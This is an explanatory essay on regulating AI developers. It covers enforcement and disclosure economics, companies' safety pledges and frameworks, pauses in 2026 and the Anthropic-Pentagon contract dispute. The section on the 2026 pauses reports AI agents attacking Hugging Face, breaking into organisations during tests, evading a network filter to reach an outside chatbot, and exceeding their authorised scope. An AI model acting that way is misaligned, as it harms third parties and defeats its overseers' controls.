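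Repeated dealings can take the place of a fine. Suppose officials' trust is worth 10 a year to a developer, which values each future year at 80% of the one before. From next year onwards, that trust is worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 and so on, or 40 in all. If officials would withdraw it for good after discovering a breach, and have an even chance of discovering one, a breach has an expected cost of 20, just enough to make the developer run promised tests that cost 20. If the developer valued each year at only half the one before, the trust would be worth 10 and the expected cost would be 5.

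Repetition also makes habitual cheating easier to detect. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching each breach, they have a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten breaches and an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty. Stigler concluded from this arithmetic that criminals have a strong incentive to make very infrequent attempts to obtain very large sums.

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a single breach that settled the competition. Suppose ignoring its safeguards once would give it a lead worth 500. Losing trust worth 40 wouldn't deter it, even if discovery were certain. It might also no longer need officials' goodwill. If the breach caused irreversible harm, finding out afterwards would not help the public. Officials need to check decisions of this kind before the developer acts, for example by making release conditional on a completed test.

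### What does silence reveal?

So far the regulator has had to find things out for herself, but if developers can prove their claims, she may be able to leave that work to them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will all do so, because buyers assume the worst about any seller that stays silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes this process, which economists call *unravelling*.

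Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Officials can't see the scores, but each developer can prove its own. If none of them publishes, officials assume each scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Once they do, the other three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and officials correctly infer its score.

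No law required any of this. The regulator needed only to be able to confirm the published scores and to be suspicious of missing ones. But the argument depends on a number of conditions, which Dranove and Jin list and which may fail for AI developers in ways like these:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers know the quality of their own products | A developer has not run the tests |
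| Disclosure costs nothing | Publishing results reveals trade secrets or helps attackers |
| Quality lies on a single, well-defined scale | A model resists one kind of misuse but not another |
| Competitors don't react strategically | Comparable scores lead to a price war |
| Customers all value higher quality, and to the same degree | Some customers care only about speed |
| The audience draws rational conclusions from silence | Officials don't notice that a result is missing |
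| The audience knows how quality varies across the market | Nobody knows how dangerous such models are in general |

If publishing were as bad for a developer as losing 15 points, the developer with 30 would stay silent, because publishing would leave it with 15 and officials assign silent firms 20. Disclosure would stop at the developer with 50, and officials could not tell the worst developer from the one with 30.

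A developer can hide a bad score more easily when officials don't know whether it ran the test. Suppose that each developer has an even chance of never having run the test, and can't prove that it hasn't. Because silent developers may have nothing to report, officials treat them as if they had scored about 41. Those that ran the test and scored 30 or 10 therefore benefit from staying silent. Even a duty to publish results may backfire by discouraging testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. A law that makes developers publish their test results should therefore also specify which tests they must run.

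People are also less suspicious of missing information than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they received repeated feedback. An agency that sees every developer's filings can learn to ask about missing information, but the general public gets less practice at this.

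Sometimes every company in an industry prefers not to disclose a product's risks. Dranove and Jin note that cigarette makers were all reluctant to publish the long-term harms of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because disclosure would have reduced demand for every brand. A developer with the safest model might likewise withhold a test showing that all current models are dangerous. Publishing a good score can also set an unwelcome precedent, because the developer may have to explain its silence when its next model does worse.

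Disclosure can distort what developers work on. Hospital report cards, for example, may have encouraged providers to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have lowered the providers' scores. If officials can check only one kind of safety, a developer has a reason to improve that kind and put less effort into the rest.

### Who gains from being checked?

Checking helps a developer that intends to keep its promises, because officials no longer have to allow for the chance that it is lying. A developer that planned to break its promises has to keep them, stop making them, or risk the penalty.

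Threats are more complicated. Suppose the earlier developer, which earns 100 a year in a state, threatens to leave over a rule that would cost it either 30 or 120. The state gains 40 from the rule if the developer stays but loses 60 if it leaves. Legislators who think the two costs equally likely expect the rule to leave the state 10 worse off, so they drop it. If they could examine the developer's accounts and found that the true cost was 30, they would know the threat was a bluff and pass the rule, and the developer would stay.

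Now suppose legislators think there is only a 30% chance that the cost is 120. They expect the state to gain 10 from the rule, so they pass it. If the cost really is 120, the developer leaves, giving up its 100, and the state loses 60. Both would have been better off if the developer could have proved that its threat was sincere. The developer therefore has good reason to open its accounts before the vote, and legislators should be suspicious if it refuses. But if the developer says it would leave on principle, legislators can learn little from its accounts about whether it would.

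A company that never bluffed can also lose leverage if it had benefited from the regulator's ignorance of its costs. In the example of a bill with a 40% chance of passing, the regulator would accept a pledge of 40 units of precaution, and the firm would offer up to 63 to avoid the bill. A regulator who doesn't know the firm's costs may settle for 45, while one who has studied them can hold out for 60.

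This gives even an honest developer a reason to resist open-ended inspection. It may welcome a check on whether it ran the promised tests and still refuse access to its accounts or board minutes. Officials who only want to check the tests could limit what inspectors look at and whom they tell, and would probably meet less resistance. They should be more sceptical if a developer cites its bargaining position as a reason to keep inspectors away from the tests themselves.

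*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* cites Fearon's two explanations of why rational parties fail to reach a peaceful bargain: they can't commit to it, and they have incentives to misrepresent what they know. Checking can reduce both problems, but a party that reveals its position first risks being exploited. A developer might reasonably offer to prove its costs only after officials have bound themselves not to use the figures to demand more.

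### Can developers check the government?

A developer that cooperates also relies on promises, such as lighter treatment for companies that report their own mistakes. Suppose it discovers a flaw that would bring a fine of 100 if officials found it, and they have a 30% chance of finding it. Staying silent has an expected cost of 30. The agency promises to fine companies only 10 if they report themselves, but it could still impose the full 100 once it has the report. The developer gains by reporting only if it thinks the agency is at least 78% likely to keep its word.

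The quality of the evidence affects how much such promises matter. Earlier theorists described settings in which a decision-maker who receives evidence from an interested party gains nothing by committing in advance to how she will respond. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, showed that this result assumes perfectly accurate evidence and need not hold otherwise. Evidence about AI models is seldom perfect, so a regulator may do better if she can commit to a rule before seeing developers' evidence.

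A developer that reports its own violation cannot easily verify that it was treated leniently, because it knows what fine it received but not what it would have received if it had kept quiet. An agency could publish its penalties for similar violations, separating companies that reported themselves from those it caught, so that developers could see whether self-reporters paid less. A statute that fixed the discount for self-reporting would be a stronger commitment, since a developer could take the agency to court for withholding it.

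## Have frontier developers kept their safety pledges?

The White House obtained safety pledges from AI companies in 2023 but set up no way to check them, so researchers have had to judge from public documents whether the companies kept them. The companies have been fairly good at publishing information but worse at showing that they carried out the expensive pledges. The company that made the most demanding promise, to stop training if safeguards fell behind, withdrew it before having to act on it.

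### Washington and Seoul

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the official fact sheet. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They promised to protect their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can copy the model. They also promised to help outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

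The companies agreed to start immediately and continue until regulations on the same issues took effect, but most of the promises had no deadline after which they could be judged broken. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

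At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers made a simpler promise to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported the following April that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Unlike most of the White House commitments, this one was easy for a government to check, since the institute knew whether it had been given access.

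Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the following February.

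Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds.

Each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether its model has reached them, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so the promise is weaker than it looks on paper. The words "as appropriate" qualify both risk assessment during training and the use of outside evaluators' results. Companies may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons. Outsiders can easily check only the deadline and the duty to explain changes.

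### What the companies could show

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each one. Two of the four independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with the other two.

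| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average in the published abstract is 52%. Other versions of the study give 53% or 54%, but the scores in the table average 52.5%.

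Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. One version of the study gives an average of 23%, which is too high to match these scores. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero.

Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

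These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, so a company could keep the other seven and say nothing about it. A company that guarded its weights well but kept the details secret, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without endangering their models.

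The scores can also overstate how well a company has kept its pledges. OpenAI received full marks for rewarding people who report flaws, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had reported in 2024 that the company's reward programme excluded problems with the models themselves. OpenAI may have widened the programme by the end of the year, or the scorers may have been lenient. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and a whistleblower who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no indicator for internal testing does not measure how long or careful the tests were.

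Vague promises made the scoring harder. For example, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the mark because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They decided to credit any constructive step, even if the company also acted against the commitment.

The scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months between signing and scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, saying what they did to fulfil it and whether they would have done it anyway.

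### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a framework is easier to check. The Midas Project, a civil society group, tracked the original 16 signatories. After the February 2025 deadline, it found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The group's press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), published by Journal of Cyber Policy, named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully kept the promise.

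METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks by December 2025. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Most of the eight were not leading developers, though Mistral and Zhipu compete with the leaders.

The deadline probably helped. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025. But the European Union and California were preparing to require such documents around the same time, so some companies might have written them without the Seoul promise.

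*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the 12 frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

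Nobody at Seoul promised to meet the standards of the nuclear industry, so a low score does not mean a company broke its promise. But some findings do concern the Seoul terms, under which it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards.

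Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, it said only that it might give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications and that it "may notify" law enforcement in those cases. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, but the revised version refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates".

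Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that the companies may have learned that their first versions were badly calibrated, or may have changed only what they told the public. But the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain such changes publicly, so weakening a commitment without explanation is one of the clearer breaches on record. Companies may also word their commitments more cautiously now that California can fine them for violating their own frameworks.

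### When is a safety report late?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and tests. The first version of the card was short. Google said the March release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

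Google had a reasonable defence based on the wording, since the Seoul signatories had promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly but had not said when. The parliamentarians had the better argument about the promise's purpose, because people who use a model in its first three weeks need the information then, whether or not its maker calls it experimental. There would have been little room for dispute if the text had required publication on the day a model became available to the public.

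Google said it had run its tests, and the delay doesn't show that it skipped them. But officials and customers could not confirm Google's claim when the model came out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. It set out AI Safety Levels, each with the safeguards needed for models of a certain capability. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outran the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time.

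Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy affected what it built. To meet its third safety level, the company says, it developed filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated that level's safeguards in May 2025, although it could not tell for certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It also says it found the safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", but it promises to follow them in some circumstances if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

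Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act when a model approached a threshold. Meanwhile the American government had turned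 towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's intended spirit. This counts in its favour, because outsiders would have found such a retreat much harder to notice.

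In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to issue risk reports every three to six months. It describes the goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". Outside experts must review the risk reports in certain circumstances, though Anthropic said its models did not yet require this. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful because pausing will be unattractive when the time comes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the old policy as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and if it meant the pledge to hold only while they were also careful, it could have stated that condition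 more prominently.

Holden Karnofsky defended the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One critic answered that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

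Whether Anthropic broke its pledge depends on what it pledged. No one has shown that it trained a model when the old policy required it to pause. The policy was also always open to revision, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length, as the Seoul commitments require. But anyone who relied on the pledge in 2023 expected it to apply when pausing became expensive. Anthropic withdrew it before then, which affects them in much the same way as breaking it would have. This is the same time inconsistency as in the flood plain example, except that Anthropic foresaw the problem and changed its policy early.

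### If a rival goes first

Other developers had already made their promises depend on what their competitors did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

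Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions elsewhere. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that matched a dangerous rival might not reach it. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic too could lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The 2023 pledge had therefore become conditional before version 3.0 removed it.

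There is a good argument for these clauses. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, withholding a similar one may prevent little harm, and a company that never adjusted its pledges might lose its customers to the least careful developer. Conditional pledges also did well in Han and colleagues' race model, but that result depended on a penalty for cheating and on everyone being able to see who had cheated. Without those, a developer may use a rival's lapse, or a mistaken report of one, as an excuse to relax its own pledges.

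The minimum standard can also fall step by step. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a rival released a similarly dangerous model with safeguards that scored 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still have stronger safeguards than its rival. Its duty to avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it is adding meaningfully, and the rival's release has already raised the risk it measures its contribution against. A third developer with the same clause could then compare itself with both of them.

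A regulator should read such a clause as a promise to be somewhat better than the worst major competitor. That promise still has some value, and the requirement to announce an adjustment lets her see when it weakens. But she can't predict OpenAI's safeguards from its framework alone. She also needs to know what its rivals will do, and some of them may be outside her jurisdiction.

### The pauses of 2026

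Months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, both it and OpenAI paused some of their work.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI also paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

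Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools after an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

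These decisions slowed the companies down in a close race, so they are better evidence of restraint than any document. The table compares them with the companies' frameworks and includes Anthropic's April decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Did the company's framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | The model's skill at cyberattacks | Apparently not; version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks |
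| OpenAI pauses Astra work without strengthened controls | Possible Critical capability, weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Yes, if the model was Critical |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the need for better controls | Perhaps |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Break-ins during tests | Apparently not; it had dropped the promise to pause |
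| OpenAI pauses training and use with tools | An agent evading a network filter | Perhaps |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A model exceeding its authority in tests | Not clearly |

OpenAI's pause in Astra work is the action that best matches an earlier pledge. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The company acted before it formally classified Astra as Critical on September 1, which is consistent with taking the rule seriously. But its own agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and a company with no framework might also have tightened its controls after such an attack.

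The "perhaps" entries depend on how one reads the same rule. If OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model failed, the framework required better ones but let OpenAI's leadership decide whether that meant stopping. GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because the framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not a tendency to exceed instructions. That tendency would matter under the rules for cyberattacks if the model was capable enough to be dangerous when it exceeded its instructions.

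Anthropic held back a model and paused some training after it had given up its promise to pause. These two decisions are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that pledges predict conduct. Its defenders can say that its concern for safety never depended on the promise. But its pause in the summer was much narrower than the one it had originally promised, which would have stopped all training of more powerful models, and it continued to release models. The pause therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept the old pledge.

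Most of the restraint followed an incident, when the companies had other reasons to stop. They faced angry victims, possible lawsuits and the risk of a repeat failure, so a company that cared only about profit might also have stopped. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview is better evidence of its character because it came before any public disaster, although the company still gave the model to selected partners. The accounts of what stopped, and for how long, also come largely from the companies.

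A pledge would be a useful predictor if companies that made it were more likely to show restraint than similar companies that didn't, or if a company behaved differently after dropping it. Two companies and a handful of pauses are too few to establish either. The record supports some narrower predictions. A developer that promises to publish a document by a certain date will probably publish one, perhaps late, and the document will leave it a lot of discretion. A developer that promises a safeguard it can afford may well build it, as Anthropic did with its filters. An official should put much less weight on a promise to give up a lead over competitors, because developers can revise such promises before they have to keep them, and nobody has yet seen one tested.

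A company's recent incidents are also a better guide than its safety framework to whether it is about to pause. But this signal is a poor basis for preventing a first disaster, because it appears only after something has gone wrong.

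## What did Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms achieve?

In early 2026 Anthropic lost its defence contracts because it would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models without two restrictions. It kept the restrictions, but the Pentagon never accepted them and turned to other suppliers.

The government acted here as a customer with coercive powers, not as a safety regulator. The developer wanted limits on its model and the government wanted them removed, which reverses the usual roles. A customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can buy from another, but a regulator who wants every developer to test its models gains much less when only some of them comply. The case is therefore better evidence about what a sincere refusal can achieve when the other side has alternatives, and about what a government can do to a company that refuses. It is weak evidence about whether a developer could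 resist a safety law.

### From a contract to a ban

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence customers permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself.

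That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, both sides took public positions. On January 9 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The same month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies.

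At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

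On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which reportedly lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought but was said to include a "safety layer". Amodei, whose competitor had just won the business, called this layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

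The formal designations followed in the first week of March, under two statutes. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform built by Palantir.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because one of the statutes requires all challenges to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The rest of the case went to Lin in San Francisco. On March 26 she issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first statute. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

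Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her best evidence was the Pentagon's four-page justification, in which Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable" negotiation had escalated into a security threat, partly because Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also acted in ways that didn't fit a fear of sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, after the designation had been signed, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

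Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, and that the statute gave Hegseth no power to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it was free to choose its suppliers.

The second statute is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding such a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's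 terms barred using Claude in an overseas military operation.

Anthropic argued that the law targeted hostile acts. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court's majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each system that used Claude. It found that hearing Anthropic after the exclusion was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. On speech, it noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and had kept pursuing a deal after Amodei's essays, and it concluded that Anthropic's refusal of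 a contract term had caused the exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" follows a list of hostile acts and should cover only manipulation that is similarly subversive or deceptive. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The company might count as a risk because it could "deny" the government access.

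| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2-1 |

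The statutes differ enough that both readings could be right, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. The two accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin's account rests on the Pentagon's written reasons, which repeatedly mention the press. The majority can reply that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's opinions for years and acted only after the company rejected its terms, although the Pentagon had also tolerated the restrictions for years.

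On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed it on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will take the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small sample. When he wrote on November 20, the request was still pending and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force.

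### Who should decide what a model may do?

The government's strongest argument is about reliability in combat. A commander can't plan an operation around a tool that might refuse an order, and nobody can fully predict when a language model will refuse. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. An officer under fire may also not have time to ask Anthropic for an exception to a restriction. Michael told the court that the company had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request one.

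The government also has a democratic argument. Congress decides what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove a president who misuses his powers, but not Anthropic's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that becomes critical to a mission and still reserves control over lawful uses.

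Anthropic replied that its two exclusions were narrow and that it had never objected to a particular military operation. It thought Claude was too unreliable to make lethal decisions, a technical judgement that a model's maker is well placed to make. It also thought "lawful" was too weak a standard for surveillance, because legislators had not written existing law with AI in mind. AI can combine and interpret millions of scattered records, which allows surveillance on a scale those legislators never had to consider.

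Anthropic also had an answer to the fear of a refusal in combat. Lin found that once the Pentagon had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. In the government version, the two exclusions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each model before using it, which could reduce the risk of an unexpected refusal but not rule one out.

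The government's arguments are good reasons to stop using Claude for military work, and perhaps to stop contractors from using it in that work. They don't justify forbidding contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to defence. Anthropic's arguments support its right to decline the terms, but not a right to the contract. Amodei acknowledged this during the talks, when he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

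### Why didn't a credible refusal win?

Anthropic's refusal was credible because the company bore its cost. By February 26 it knew it risked losing the $200 million agreement and its business with other agencies and defence contractors. A company that had adopted the two exclusions only for publicity would have had a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, unless it expected the courts to protect it.

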